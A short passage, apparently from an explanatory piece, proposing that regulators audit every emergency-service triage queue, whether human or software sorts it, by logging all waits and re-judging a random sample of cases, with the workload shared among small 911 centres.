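Regulators could avoid that problem by applying the checks to every queue, whether a person or software sorts it. Every emergency service would then have to log all its waits, including those of diverted people, and have someone re-judge a random sample of cases. The sample in the earlier example took about 120 hours of work. A large ambulance service could manage that each year, but a small 911 centre would probably need to share the work with neighbouring centres.
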